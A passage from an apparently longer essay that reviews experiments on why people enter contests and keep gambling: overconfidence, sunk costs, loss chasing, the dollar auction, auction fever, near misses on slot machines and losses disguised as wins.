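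In a second experiment, Cain and colleagues prompted half of the subjects to think about their rivals by having them estimate everyone's scores before choosing a contest. The share who entered the easy contest was practically the same with or without the prompt, at 64% or 65%. Subjects could also decline both contests in return for a 10% chance of $15, but only 15% did. Cain and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that people underestimate the competition, and that reminding them it exists does not help. Experience may not help much either, since excess entry into easy contests persisted through 12 rounds with full feedback in Moore and Cain's experiment.

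The people who enter hard contests tend to be the minority who think they are better than others at the task. Only 11 of the 53 people who chose the hard quiz would have done better in the easy contest. This self-selection may be why people in difficult businesses can seem so confident, even though most people are pessimistic about difficult tasks.

Following a sport may make betting on it look easy. If favourites win two games out of three, a fan who always picks the favourite will be right most of the time, and will notice their own success more than the equal success of other fans. But betting against the point spread removes that advantage, because the favourite has to win by more than the bookmaker's margin. If this account is right, people will bet too readily on the leagues they watch every week and avoid sports they know little about. However, Cain and colleagues did not study gamblers,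 and bettors play against the bookmaker's price rather than competing with other fans for rank.

### Betting where one feels competent

Confidence may not be needed to explain why people enter contests of skill. In 1991, the psychologists Chip Heath and Amos Tversky proposed that people like to bet on subjects they feel they know. Self-described football experts preferred betting on games to betting on a chance device, while others preferred the device. People also prefer betting on their own dart throws to betting on equally likely random events.

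When chance set the ranks, every entrant had the same odds, but when skill set them, subjects didn't know their odds, and their own ability was involved. They may have entered more often in the skill condition because they liked that kind of bet, which is a problem for Camerer and Lovallo's interpretation that subjects overrated their chances.

Grieco and Hogarth ran an experiment at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona. Subjects took a 20-question test and then made six choices between two gambles. One gamble had known, even odds of, for example, winning €3 or losing €1. The other involved similar amounts, but the chance of winning depended on how the subject's test score ranked among the other subjects' scores. A control group chose between the same gambles but knew only that the second one's chance of winning was unknown. People chose the uncertain gamble 47% of the time when it depended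 on their own rank and 33% of the time when it did not.

Grieco and Hogarth concluded that overconfidence played no part, because people who took a hard version of the test overestimated their scores and people who took an easy version underestimated them, yet the two groups chose the uncertain gamble about equally often. But the gamble depended on rank, not score, and people who underestimate their score on an easy test can still overestimate their rank. Subjects later estimated their chance of winning at 58% on average. Anyone who believed that had good reason to bet on their rank rather than take a 50% gamble, whether or not they enjoyed feeling competent.

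A better test would use each person's own estimate. Suppose a fan thinks she has a 60% chance of being right about Saturday's game. She can bet on the game or draw a ball from a bag in which 60 of the 100 balls win, with the same prize for either. If she is only overconfident, she should have no preference, because the 60% already includes her overconfidence. If she prefers the game, she likes betting on her own judgement. The researchers could then tell her how often her past predictions were right, which should reduce her overconfidence but might not change her liking for such bets.

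In *The Impact of Overconfidence and Ambiguity Attitude on Market Entry*, Gutierrez, Åstebro and Obloj (2020) changed people's confidence and found evidence for both explanations. Confidence affected entry into contests of skill but not contests of chance. Whatever their confidence, people also sought out unknown odds when the result depended on their own skill. Bocconi University reports that this preference accounted for 36% of the difference in entry between the two kinds of contest. If the same holds for sports betting, correcting bettors' beliefs would remove only part of the appeal.

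### What poker and chess players predicted

Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in Tournaments*, studied people who had paid to enter real competitions. Before two poker tournaments in a California casino and a chess tournament in Portugal, they asked players to predict what percentage of the field they would finish ahead of, and paid them for accurate forecasts. About 300 players answered.

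| | Poker, winter | Poker, spring | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | $10 | $20 | €3 or €6 |
| Average forecast too high by (percentage points) | 10.0 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Variation in results that forecasts explained | 0.1% | 0.7% | 39% |

Players in all three tournaments were too optimistic on average. The chess players' forecasts were still informative, but the poker players' were no more informative than random guesses. Players who didn't take part might have been more modest, but the 33 chess players who gave no forecast would have had to underestimate their results by about 13 points on average to cancel the bias of those who did.

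Park and Santos-Pinto also offered bets to the players in the spring poker tournament and the chess tournament. The poker players could take a sure $2 or choose a bet that paid more the higher they had to finish, up to $20 for reaching the top 10%. The $20 bet was the most popular. A third of the players chose it, and 6 of those 48 won. Poker players earned $2.01 on average, almost exactly the sure amount. Chess players could take a sure €1 and earned €1.65 on average, so they gained from knowing how good they were.

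Luck has so much influence on one poker tournament that even a player who knew their skill precisely could not predict the result well. The players' forecasts therefore do not show that they knew nothing about their own skill. Their mistake was to make bold forecasts despite the role of luck. In the winter tournament, 35% of players expected to finish in the top fifth.

Differences in feedback probably explain much of the contrast. Most of the chess players had an Elo rating, a number based on their results and the strength of their opponents, and the organisers posted the ratings at the door. A poker player who loses early can blame the cards, and bad luck may be the real reason. Park and Santos-Pinto also suggest that poker tournaments attract more optimists. A weak chess player still gets eight rounds of play for the entry fee, while a weak poker player may be out within minutes, so people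 who expect to do badly have less reason to enter poker tournaments.

Yet even with good feedback, the chess players were not realistic. They knew fairly accurately how many rivals had lower ratings than theirs, but they would have made better forecasts if they had used that knowledge more fully. Heck, Benjamin, Simons and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*, surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. These players put their true ability an average of 89 Elo points above their rating. A player 89 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score about 6.3 points in a ten-game match, compared with 5 against an equal opponent. Improving players may be right that their rating lags behind their ability, but Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback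 doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence* reports that most players still thought they were underrated several months later, after their ratings had been updated.

Players can stay this optimistic even with a public rating. Poker players and sports bettors have even less to correct them, because they have only their own noisy results to go on.

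## Experiments on sunk costs and chasing losses

Overconfidence may bring someone to a poker table, but it does little to explain why they stay after losing $200. Two of the candidate explanations apply only to people who have already lost money, and they are easy to confuse. The sunk-cost fallacy is continuing because one has already spent money that cannot be recovered. Loss chasing is taking more risk to win back what one has lost.

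Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, illustrate the sunk cost fallacy with a story adapted from Thaler. A man wins a ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. There is a blizzard on the day of the game. The man wants to stay at home, but his friend wants to go because he doesn't want to waste the $12. Going to the game won't bring the $12 back, whereas a bettor who loses $12 on one race and bets $12 on the next would cancel the loss by winning. Someone who wants to avoid waste has to use the thing they paid for, but someone who wants to get even can try on any race or at the roulette table.

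### Paying more than ten francs for ten francs

In Shubik's dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay their bids but only the highest gets the dollar, so a bidder who falls behind can continue because of sunk costs or to win back losses. In the best-known result, which Keith Murnighan reported in 2002, about 70 executive MBA students took the bidding for a $20 bill to $2,000, after reaching $54 for another in the previous round. But the top bidders did not have to pay in full, and they may have guessed this while bidding.

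Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, ran the auction with real payments and no audience. Students at Swiss universities passed a test on the rules, then bid by computer for 10 Swiss francs (about $10.50) in anonymous groups of four. They could lose most of what they had earned in the session. The researchers repeated the auction with experienced managers and tried several ways of preparing people for it, with seven groups in each condition.

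| Bidders | Groups (of 7) whose top bid passed CHF 10 |
|---|---|
| Students, first auction | 6 |
| The same students, second auction | 1 |
| Students who had just played an ordinary auction | 5 |
| Students who had set themselves a limit | 5 |
| Students who had seen the first groups' losses | 1 |
| Managers, first auction | 4 |
| The same managers, second auction | 3 |

In the first row, the winners lost CHF 4.64 on average, and the two top bidders together paid more than CHF 20 for the CHF 10. If two bidders raised each other by 25 centimes at a time and followed the equilibrium that Ødegaard and Zheng derived, the price would pass CHF 10 in only about 14% of auctions. It did so in six of the seven groups, far too many to be explained by chance.

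A wish to win does not by itself explain the overbidding. When only the winner had to pay, nobody bid more than CHF 10.50 for the CHF 10 prize. But that rule also removed the losing bidder's reason to continue, whether that was to avoid wasting earlier bids or to break even.

Most bidders seem to have started out hoping for a profit, since 24 of the 28 students who set a limit beforehand chose CHF 10 or less. During the auction, 11 of the 28 broke their limits, although the screen displayed the limit and warned them when they passed it. One of these auctions reached CHF 111. One bidder wrote afterwards that "the rise of excitement made me lose my sense of the game", and another mentioned an urge to keep bidding in order to win. The social psychologist Allan Teger, who studied the game in the 1970s, summed up the behavior in the title of his 1980 book, *Too Much Invested to Quit*.

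Hafenbrädl and Woike then moved the game online, with a 50-cent prize and a computer as the rival. People bid 65 cents on average in one experiment and 42 cents in a larger one with 1,001 participants. Many again broke their own limits, 73% in the first experiment and 61% in the second. Some participants had to imagine in advance that they had bid 48 cents and the rival had bid 50, so that staying in would mean bidding more than the prize. That did not help either. In the larger experiment, 95% of people in the basic version lost money, but the computer never gave up before 110 cents, so everyone who placed a bid was certain to lose. The 95% therefore shows that almost everyone bids, while the average bid shows how far they go.

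People learn this game, unlike the company problem. The students in the second row of the table had mostly learned after one auction, perhaps because the loss was large, immediate and easy to understand. In another laboratory version, Morone, Nuzzo and Caferra (2019) found that individuals did worse than groups at first but almost as well by the final rounds.

This evidence shows that people escalate, but not that sunk costs are the reason, since even a bidder who ignores past bids may find the next small raise attractive. To isolate the effect of past spending, researchers have to vary it while keeping future costs, odds and payoffs the same.

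### Theatre tickets and an unfinished plane

Arkes and Blumer tested the sunk cost effect at the Ohio University theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 people who asked for a season ticket in 1982 either the normal $15 or a discounted $13 or $8, and told those who got a discount that it was a promotion. They colour coded the tickets so they could count how many each group used. The researchers left out six people who had bought as couples.

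| Price paid | Buyers | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price attended more often for about six months, and then the difference disappeared. This is probably the most cited evidence for the sunk-cost effect in real behaviour, but it is fairly weak. The groups were small, and the price paid had no statistically significant effect in the overall analysis. The first-half differences were significant only in separate one-tailed tests. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if people were reacting to the amount they had spent.

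The effects were much larger in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor launched a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the money. When other students were asked whether they would spend their last $1 million to start the same project, only 10 of 60 said yes. In another experiment, students who read that the $10 million had already been spent put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, against 34% for students who read the version without past spending. Either the past spending made them more optimistic or they were justifying a choice they wanted to make. Arkes and Blumer thought people continue mainly because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted the money.

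The plane was imaginary, however, so students lost nothing by finishing it. The two versions also differ in more than the spending, because a team that has completed 90% of a plane has shown that it can build one.

### Why sunk costs are hard to assign

To measure the sunk cost effect, a researcher needs two groups that have spent different amounts but face the same future costs and benefits. Charging the groups different prices changes other things too. Someone who gets a $15 theater ticket for $8 has $7 more to spend on the cinema, and may also take the low price as a sign that the plays are bad. Giving $7 to everyone who paid full price would make the groups equally wealthy, but those people might then not feel that they had spent more.

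Letting people see the price before they decide whether to buy creates another problem, because a high price drives away those who care least about the theatre. The remaining buyers would go more often even if they ignored what they had paid. Using effort instead of money doesn't solve the problem, since people who have worked longer are more tired or more skilled. And when an investment has failed, people learn something from the failure about the chances of success.

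Arkes and Blumer answered the point about wealth by noting that a $2 discount came to 6 cents a week, which is convincing for the $13 group. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) argue in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that the theatre result is still open to the objection that price signals quality.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' own online experiment controls for information and selection. They told 1,806 people that a ticket to a paid counting task would cost $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, and drew the price only after people had agreed to buy. The price therefore revealed nothing about the task and could not affect who bought a ticket. People who paid $2.50 worked 1.1 minutes longer than those who paid $0.50, in a task that took almost 14 minutes on average. This effect is small for a $2 difference in price, and its statistical significance was borderline. The people who paid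 more were also $2 poorer, so they might have worked longer to reach an earnings target, though the researchers report evidence against this.

### Small effects, no effect and the reverse

The same researchers also tested sunk time on YouTube, using a browser extension that let viewers skip the advertisement before a video immediately, after the normal five seconds, or after ten. Across 11,328 videos, the longer wait did not make people watch for longer overall, and more of them left before the video started.

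Most earlier field trials had also found no sunk-cost effect. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite studies of water purification, mosquito nets and extra tutoring in which people who had paid more did not use the product more. But in a study in Ecuador, attendance was higher at schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. The researchers suspect that most of these trials were unlikely to find an effect because they relied on discounts. Someone who has paid less than the normal price already feels ahead and has no loss to make up for, while someone who has paid more than they expected may use the product more to get their money's worth. Their own experiment therefore included higher prices, but the effect was too small to show whether gains and losses worked differently.

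Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no standard sunk-cost bias when participants decided whether to put more money into a project after an initial investment. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Still in Search of the Sunk Cost Bias* (2020), the experimenters set the size of the first investment and whether the participant was responsible for it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues interpreted the results as a reverse effect, in which people who had invested more were less committed. Zeelenberg and van Dijk had reported a reverse effect in 1997, in a paper subtitled "Sometimes we have too much invested to gamble".

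Other researchers still find the ordinary sunk cost effect. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had subjects invest time and effort, and concluded that a single tendency covers many kinds of spent resources. They distinguish it from the endowment effect, which is valuing something more because one owns it. Someone who refuses to give up a prize they worked for may be showing either. The preprint *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes the survey evidence as well documented but the behavioural evidence as "limited and inconsistent". That seems fair, because people are much more likely to say they would keep putting money into a losing venture than to do so in controlled experiments with real money.

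### When past spending is a good reason to continue

Some persistence that looks like a fallacy is sensible. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* collects arguments for this, including one from McAfee and his co-authors (2007) that you can often judge from past spending how close you are to success.

Suppose a prize worth $4 is buried in one of ten places, and each dig costs $1. You would need 5.5 digs on average to find it, so the search isn't worth starting. But if you have already dug seven empty holes, only three places remain. You now need two more digs on average, which cost $2, so continuing is worthwhile. To an observer, this could look like chasing losses, because you have already spent $7 looking for a $4 prize.

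Persistence can also be a reasonable way to learn. Someone who drops every project as soon as a better one appears may never finish any, or learn what a finished one is worth. On this view, the sunk cost effect should shrink when people can learn about their options as they go. The essay lists several experiments where it did, including one by Daniel Friedman and colleagues, *Searching for the sunk cost fallacy* (2007).

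None of this applies to roulette or lotteries. McAfee and his co-authors note that the amount already spent is irrelevant to a rational decision when the chance of success at each step is exactly constant, as it is in these games. In other kinds of betting, losses do provide information, but it is mostly a reason to stop. A sports bettor who has lost 40 of 60 bets has learned something about their skill, and a bidder whose rival has answered fifteen raises has learned that the rival is stubborn.

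### Planned and actual stopping points

The evidence on loss chasing is stronger than the evidence on sunk costs. In 1990, Thaler and Eric Johnson found that people take more risk after a loss if the gamble gives them a chance to break even. Barberis's casino model predicts that people will enter planning to stop when they are losing and continue when they are winning, and will then do the reverse. Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction on financial traders and in experiments in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice*. Their 2023 working paper gives the details.

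The trading records came from an online broker with 187,521 customers in more than 150 countries, who opened 15.6 million positions between 2013 and 2015. They mostly bet on exchange rates with borrowed money, and the typical position lasted 3.6 hours. Active retail traders in this market lose money on average. The records are unusual because the broker required customers to plan every position by setting a gain and a loss at which it would close automatically. Customers could change these limits later or close the position by hand.

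The largest group of traders, 46%, usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so they planned to accept small losses while waiting for larger gains. Another 32% usually did the opposite, and 22% usually kept the default of equal limits. But traders most often responded to a losing position by moving the loss limit further away, and to a winning one by closing it before it reached the gain limit. As a percentage of the traders' own money, the median position's gain limit was 3.9 points larger than its loss limit at opening, but its loss limit was 5.5 points larger than its gain limit at closing. Fewer than 40% of positions ended in a loss, but the losses were much bigger than the gains.

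Heimer and colleagues could not tell from these records whether traders had abandoned their plans because of the loss or because they had changed their minds about the market, and the traders may also have been overconfident. In the experiments, therefore, people bet 50 cents at a time on a fair 50:50 gamble whose odds they knew. The main experiment had 295 online participants in three groups. The first group could accept or refuse a single gamble. The second could play up to 26 rounds and stop after any of them. The third could also play up to 26 rounds, but first chose a gain limit and a loss limit that they could not change.

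People offered only one round were less willing to gamble than either of the other two groups, by at least 20 percentage points. Comparing those two groups shows the difference between what people plan and what they do.

| | Binding limits chosen in advance | Free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Took the first gamble | 95% | 82% |
| More likely to play beyond round 4 after | winning round 1, by 11 points | losing round 1, by 27 points |
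| Finished behind | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Finished ahead | 39.5% | 48.1% |

The plans were lopsided, as Barberis predicted. Of the people who entered with binding limits, 84% set a lower limit for losses than for gains. On average, they planned to stop after losing $4.20 or winning $7.99. (The last two rows of the table use simulations of these plans, and the actual results of people who were free to stop.)

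The last two rows also suggest why people may not notice that chasing is a problem. More people finished ahead when they could chase their losses, because many who lost early won the money back. A player who counted winning evenings would therefore conclude that chasing works. But the gamble was fair, so the average result was zero with or without a plan, and the smaller number of losers lost more each. In a casino, the house edge would also cost players money, on average, in every extra round.

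Heimer and colleagues then tested whether people enter because a plan can turn even bets into something like a lottery ticket. They offered 148 other people a choice between a sure sum and two single gambles. One gamble had the pattern of results that the earlier participants' plans would have produced, with many small losses and a few large gains, and the other had the pattern their actual decisions produced. About three quarters chose to gamble, and 77% of those chose the gamble based on the plans.

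### How far the results support Barberis

The experiments support Barberis's main predictions. People who would refuse a single fair gamble accept it as part of a series, planning to stop after losses, but then keep gambling after they lose. Neither expected utility theory nor probability weighting without a reference point predicts this combination. The maximum of 26 rounds is also the shortest length at which Tversky and Kahneman's median subject would enter the casino in Barberis's model.

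The brokerage data fit less well. Only 39% of individual positions started with the loss limit closer than the gain limit, while 34% started with the gain limit closer, so plans to cut losses were common but far from universal. The experiments used low stakes, fair odds and money provided by the experimenters. When Heimer and colleagues did not give people an endowment to invest at the start, only 24% accepted the single gamble, though the differences between the groups remained similar. People also eventually stopped playing, whereas under Ebert and Strack's theorem naive gamblers with unlimited time would never stop.

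It is harder to tell whether people foresee their own behaviour. Entry was 13 points higher when limits were binding, which Heimer and colleagues interpret as a sign that some people know they will not keep to a plan and want to be held to it. But in another experiment, 149 people set limits before learning whether these would be binding. They were about as willing to gamble when the limits were not binding, and 81% of those who reached a non-binding limit went past it. People who expected to break their limits should have been much less willing to gamble when nothing enforced them. Perhaps making a plan is enough to make the gamble look attractive. The Swiss students who set limits in the dollar auction had a similar experience.

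If betting companies let customers raise their optional limits during a losing evening, the limits may encourage customers to start betting without helping them to stop.

The results also bear on whether chasing losses is a mistake or a preference. Heimer and colleagues had 160 people play one round, then asked for the most they were willing to win or lose in total, including that round. Their choices were the same as in the ordinary game, but they now mostly chose to stop sooner after losses, in line with the plans others had made in advance. People seem to prefer cutting their losses when they consider their total result, but don't act on that preference when they decide one bet at a time.

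### Losses on paper and settled losses

Some experiments find that people take more risk after losses, while others find that they become more cautious. In 2016, Alex Imas proposed that the difference depends on whether the loss is a paper loss or a realised one, as Heimer and colleagues summarise. A paper loss is one that the person could still reverse before closing the account, such as a fall in the price of a share they still own. A realised loss is one they have settled. In a series of experiments, Imas found that people took more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones.

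Prospect theory can produce both reactions if settling a loss moves the reference point. Suppose someone has lost $20 and can now bet another $20 on a fair coin. Before the loss is settled, they compare being $20 down for certain with an even chance of being $40 down or back to zero. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, the certain loss has a value of −31.4 and the bet has a value of −26.2, so they bet. Once they have settled and accepted the loss, they start again from zero. The same bet now offers a gain or loss of $20 and has a value of −8.4, compared with zero for not betting, so they refuse.

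Whether people chase losses also depends on the kind of gamble. Heimer and colleagues cite two later studies, by Kirby Nielsen and by Christoph Merkle and colleagues, in which people stopped chasing losses when the gamble offered only small gains and a small chance of a large loss, which gave them little prospect of getting even.

Losses in an online betting account could feel either settled or like paper losses. Legally, each loss is settled once the match or spin is over. But the money left the customer's bank when they made the deposit, so after a losing bet they hand nothing over. They only see their balance fall, say from $100 to $80, and the next bet might restore it. If people treat the account as open until they withdraw what is left, a running balance should make their losses feel like paper losses and encourage chasing more than paying cash for each bet at a counter would.

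This is an inference, because Imas did not study betting accounts. A bettor who keeps a mental total for the whole season might chase losses however the company handles the money. A bookmaker could test the inference by choosing some customers at random, returning their balances to their banks every night, and asking them to deposit again before their next bet. If Imas's distinction applies to betting accounts, those customers should bet less after a losing day than customers whose balances stay in the account.

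## Experiments on excitement, near misses and the wish to win

Loss chasers keep playing to win their money back. Others may continue because the game excites them or because they like to win, whatever the prize is worth. If so, they may be paying for something they want. But people who overrate their chances also keep playing at a loss, and they can look just as excited. Experiments can separate enjoyment from misjudged odds by offering a worthless prize, so that no belief about the odds could justify a bid, or by telling people the best strategy, so that they don't have to work it out themselves.

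### Paying to win nothing

In *Experimental comparison of multi-stage and one-stage contests* (Sheremeta, 2010), 84 students at Purdue University competed in groups of four for a prize of 120 laboratory francs, worth $2. Each round, every player received 120 francs to bid with and paid their bid whether they won or lost. A player's chance of winning was their share of the total bid. In equilibrium, each player bids 22.5 francs, which gives them a one in four chance of the prize and an average profit of 7.5 francs.

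The students bid 34.1 francs on average and lost 4.1 francs per round. Their bids fell over the 30 rounds but never reached the equilibrium. If the students cared only about money, their mistake was larger than it looks, because the most profitable bid against three rivals who each bid 34.1 francs is only about 8.5 francs.

At the end of the session, subjects bid once more, knowing that the prize was worth nothing and that they would still have to pay. About 42% of them bid something.

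| Bid for the worthless prize | Share of subjects | Their average bid when the prize was real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 francs | 58% | 31 francs |
| Up to 30 francs | 30% | 38 francs |
| More than 30 francs | 12% | 62 francs |

People who paid more to win a contest with no prize also bid more for real prizes. Most of them had played 60 rounds by then, so they probably understood the rules, and the link remained when Sheremeta controlled for their scores on a quiz about the instructions. *Endowment Origin, Demographic Effects and Individual Preferences in Contests* found the same link in a later experiment.

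Sheremeta calculated that the average bid for the worthless prize, 11.8 francs, is what people would bid if winning itself were worth 63 francs, or about a dollar. Adding 63 francs to the real prize gives an equilibrium bid of 34.3 francs, almost exactly what the students bid. But this calculation assumes that everyone values winning at 63 francs. The 58% who bid nothing for the worthless prize still bid 31 francs for the real one, so their overbidding was about 60% as large as the average. They must have had another reason to overbid, perhaps confusion or the free money they received every round.

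Bidding a few francs cost subjects only cents, so some may have bid for the worthless prize out of boredom, and others may have enjoyed making somebody else lose. In *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2018) therefore measured the wish to win separately from attitudes to risk and to other people's earnings.

Sheremeta also ran a knockout version, in which the winners of two pairs met in a final. Finalists bid 47.2 francs on average, although the equilibrium was 30. In extra sessions, the computer dictated the first-round bids, so finalists had still spent money but had not got there by bidding aggressively. They bid 35.3 francs in the final, close to the 33.5 that people bid in a two-player contest with no earlier round. The original finalists seem to have bid more mostly because the most competitive people tend to reach the final, rather than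 because of the money they had already spent.

### The same auction against people and computers

Wouter van den Bos and colleagues (2008) used a common-value auction to separate the wish to win from faulty reasoning. They taught their subjects the best bidding strategy, which removed the need for contingent reasoning. The subjects then bid close to the rational amount against computers but still overpaid against other people.

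Charness and Levin's subjects overbid for cards even without a rival, which seems to contradict this result, but nobody had told them how to bid. People seem to overbid for at least two reasons, and teaching them how to bid removes only one.

The subjects might have expected human rivals to overbid and felt they had to keep up. That would be a poor reason to bid more, because in an auction like the one for the jar of coins, the most profitable discount stays the same even when rivals bid much closer to their estimates. Someone who knows this and still bids higher must either want something besides the money or not believe the advice.

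Other researchers have also found that people bid differently against human rivals. They compared a second-price auction among people with an equivalent auction against a random number generator. The best strategy in both is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. *Bid outcome processing in Vickrey auctions* cites earlier evidence that people's bids vary more, and stray further from this strategy, when the rivals are human.

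Overbidding for ordinary goods is harder to interpret. *Competition strength influences individual preferences in an auction game* points out that someone unsure what a painting is worth may learn from rivals' bids and come to value it more. Such a bidder could pay more than they had planned without being excited by the contest.

### Wanting to win or hating to lose

People may pay to win because they enjoy winning or because they dislike losing. Mauricio Delgado and colleagues (2008) tried to distinguish these motives with brain scans. Seventeen people bid against a rival they had briefly met, and also played a lottery against a computer. The possible payoffs were the same, but in the lottery the computer set the player's bid, and the player chose only whether to take part. Losing cost nothing in either game.

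The researchers measured activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that becomes more active with rewards and less active with losses. Activity rose about equally after wins in the two games, but it dropped further after a lost auction than after a lost lottery. People with larger drops also overbid more often, with a correlation of about 0.5. Delgado and colleagues concluded that people overbid more from fear of losing the contest than from joy of winning it.

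The sample was small, and the two games differed in more than the opponent. Players chose their own bids only in the auction, so they may have been reacting to a choice of their own that had failed.

The researchers then tested their idea in an auction without scans. One group received 15 experimental dollars before each round and had to return them if they lost. Another group was promised the same 15 dollars if they won. Both rules produce the same payoffs, but the first group bid more. After subtracting the 15 dollars, the seller earned an average of 45.62 from the first group and 42.41 from the second. In an ordinary auction without the 15 dollars, the seller earned 40.88, while equilibrium bidding would have brought in about 33. Bidders therefore already overbid in the ordinary auction, and the threat of a loss made them overbid more.

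This result is weaker evidence about fear of losing a contest, because people generally dislike handing back money even without a rival. Bidders who disliked risk also had reason to bid above the equilibrium in these auctions, since a higher bid makes a win more likely. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* found that people in second-price auctions overbid less once they had learned how the auction worked and could lose money that felt like their own. Laboratory experiments may therefore overstate how much people would overbid with their own money.

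### Rivals, deadlines and fibreglass cows

In 1999, Chicago displayed painted fibreglass cows on its streets and then auctioned them for charity. The auctioneers had valued the 75 cows in the online auction at an average of $3,217 each, but they sold for an average of $18,051. The 65 cows in the live auction had an average estimate of $4,081 and sold for an average of $32,300, with one reaching $110,000.

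Researchers use the term "auction fever" for bidding that excitement pushes past what people meant to pay, though economists still dispute whether it exists. Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, studied it in live and online charity auctions of cow sculptures. In their model, rivalry, time pressure and an audience raise a bidder's arousal, and arousal makes decisions worse. Live auctions have all three, which might explain why the cows sold there for more, relative to their estimates, than those sold online. But the cows and the buyers differed between the live and online sales. Some buyers may also have wanted to give generously, and an estimate is a poor guide to the price of something nobody has sold before.

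Laboratory experiments can vary one condition at a time. *Real competitors enhance thrill of auctions* (2015) describes work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology by Marc Adam and his co-authors, who tested how time pressure and human competitors affect bidders' arousal and bids. Competing against real people made the auctions more exciting. A later experiment on group buying found that introducing rivalry reduced buyers' profits. These experiments support part of the model, but arousal and poor decisions can occur together without the arousal causing the decisions, since someone who has just bid too much has a reason to feel nervous.

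### Near misses

A slot machine player has a near miss when the machine shows two cherries and the third stops just off the line. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim learns that their aim is nearly right, but a near miss on a slot machine gives no information about the next spin, because each result is random.

Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, had 40 volunteers play a machine with two reels of six symbols. Either the player or the computer picked a symbol on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same symbol. In every six spins, on average, the right reel stopped on the matching symbol once, one place away twice, and further off three times. After each spin, players rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue.

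Near misses were less pleasant than other losses, yet they made people want to play more, though only when players had picked the symbol themselves. Players also rated their chances higher on those spins, although the odds were the same. Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistakenly take a near miss as a sign that they are getting better at the game.

In a second group of 15 people, near misses activated some of the same parts of the brain as wins did, in the striatum and the insula. But players in these experiments did not stake their own money, and the ratings measured how much they wanted to continue, not how long they would have played.

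### Do near misses make people play longer?

In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019) reviewed studies that counted how often people played, and found little consistent evidence of a near-miss effect. In these studies, experimenters typically let people win for a while, then secretly stopped the wins and counted further spins.

One of the most cited studies, by Kassinove and Schare, varied how often near misses occurred. After the wins stopped, people who had seen near misses on 30% of spins kept playing for an average of 10.3 spins, compared with 5.9 for those who had seen them on 15% and 6.7 for those who had seen them on 45%. The number of extra spins varied so widely within each group that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference.

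In another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues, near misses seemed to keep people playing. But the first 48 spins included 12 near misses and 9 wins, and every win came straight after a near miss, so a near miss was followed by a win 75% of the time. Players who carried on after a near miss had learned a real pattern in that machine, but one that would not hold in a casino.

Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents and had a one in five chance of paying 40 cents, so players gained 3 cents on average. After 300 plays, the wins stopped without warning. Half of the students saw near misses in their place, in which the first two of three lights matched. The others saw the last two lights match, so the first light already ruled out a win. The 178 students who played beyond 300 rounds continued for about as long in both groups. Eight pigeons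 playing for food pecked less with near misses in one version and more in another, but both differences could have been due to chance.

These experiments may have missed a real effect. In another test, pigeons pecked eagerly at a light that signalled food, but seeing the light more often did not make them continue for longer once the food stopped. Counting plays after the wins end may therefore be an insensitive method. The students also pressed a single button and could not choose a symbol, whereas near misses had encouraged Clark's players only when they chose for themselves. A better test would let people choose symbols on a machine that still pays out occasionally and decide when to leave.

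Several later studies have also found that near misses are frustrating but increase the wish to play. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* lists some of them and notes that measurements of skin sweating, a sign of arousal, have given inconsistent results. The claim that near misses make people play longer has not held up as well, though papers such as *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* still treat it as established.

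### Losses disguised as wins

Modern slot machines let people bet on many lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Suppose a player makes 100 such bets, staking $20 in total. Twelve spins pay $1.20 each, 30 pay 12 cents each and the rest pay nothing, so the player gets back $18. Only 12 spins made a profit, but the machine signalled a win on 42. Someone who remembers each spin only as a win or a loss, as in Simon's simplified pay-offs, will have a much better impression of the game than the $2 loss justifies.

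Sound seems to contribute to this mistake. In *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature…*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) had people play a realistic simulator with the usual cheerful sounds, and again with a negative sound after every loss, including losses disguised as wins. With the negative sound, people's pauses before the next spin were more alike after disguised and ordinary losses. Only under some conditions did they also give lower estimates of how often they had won.

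Ordinary near misses can also distort players' estimates of how often they won. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found two studies in which players reported significantly more wins after near misses.

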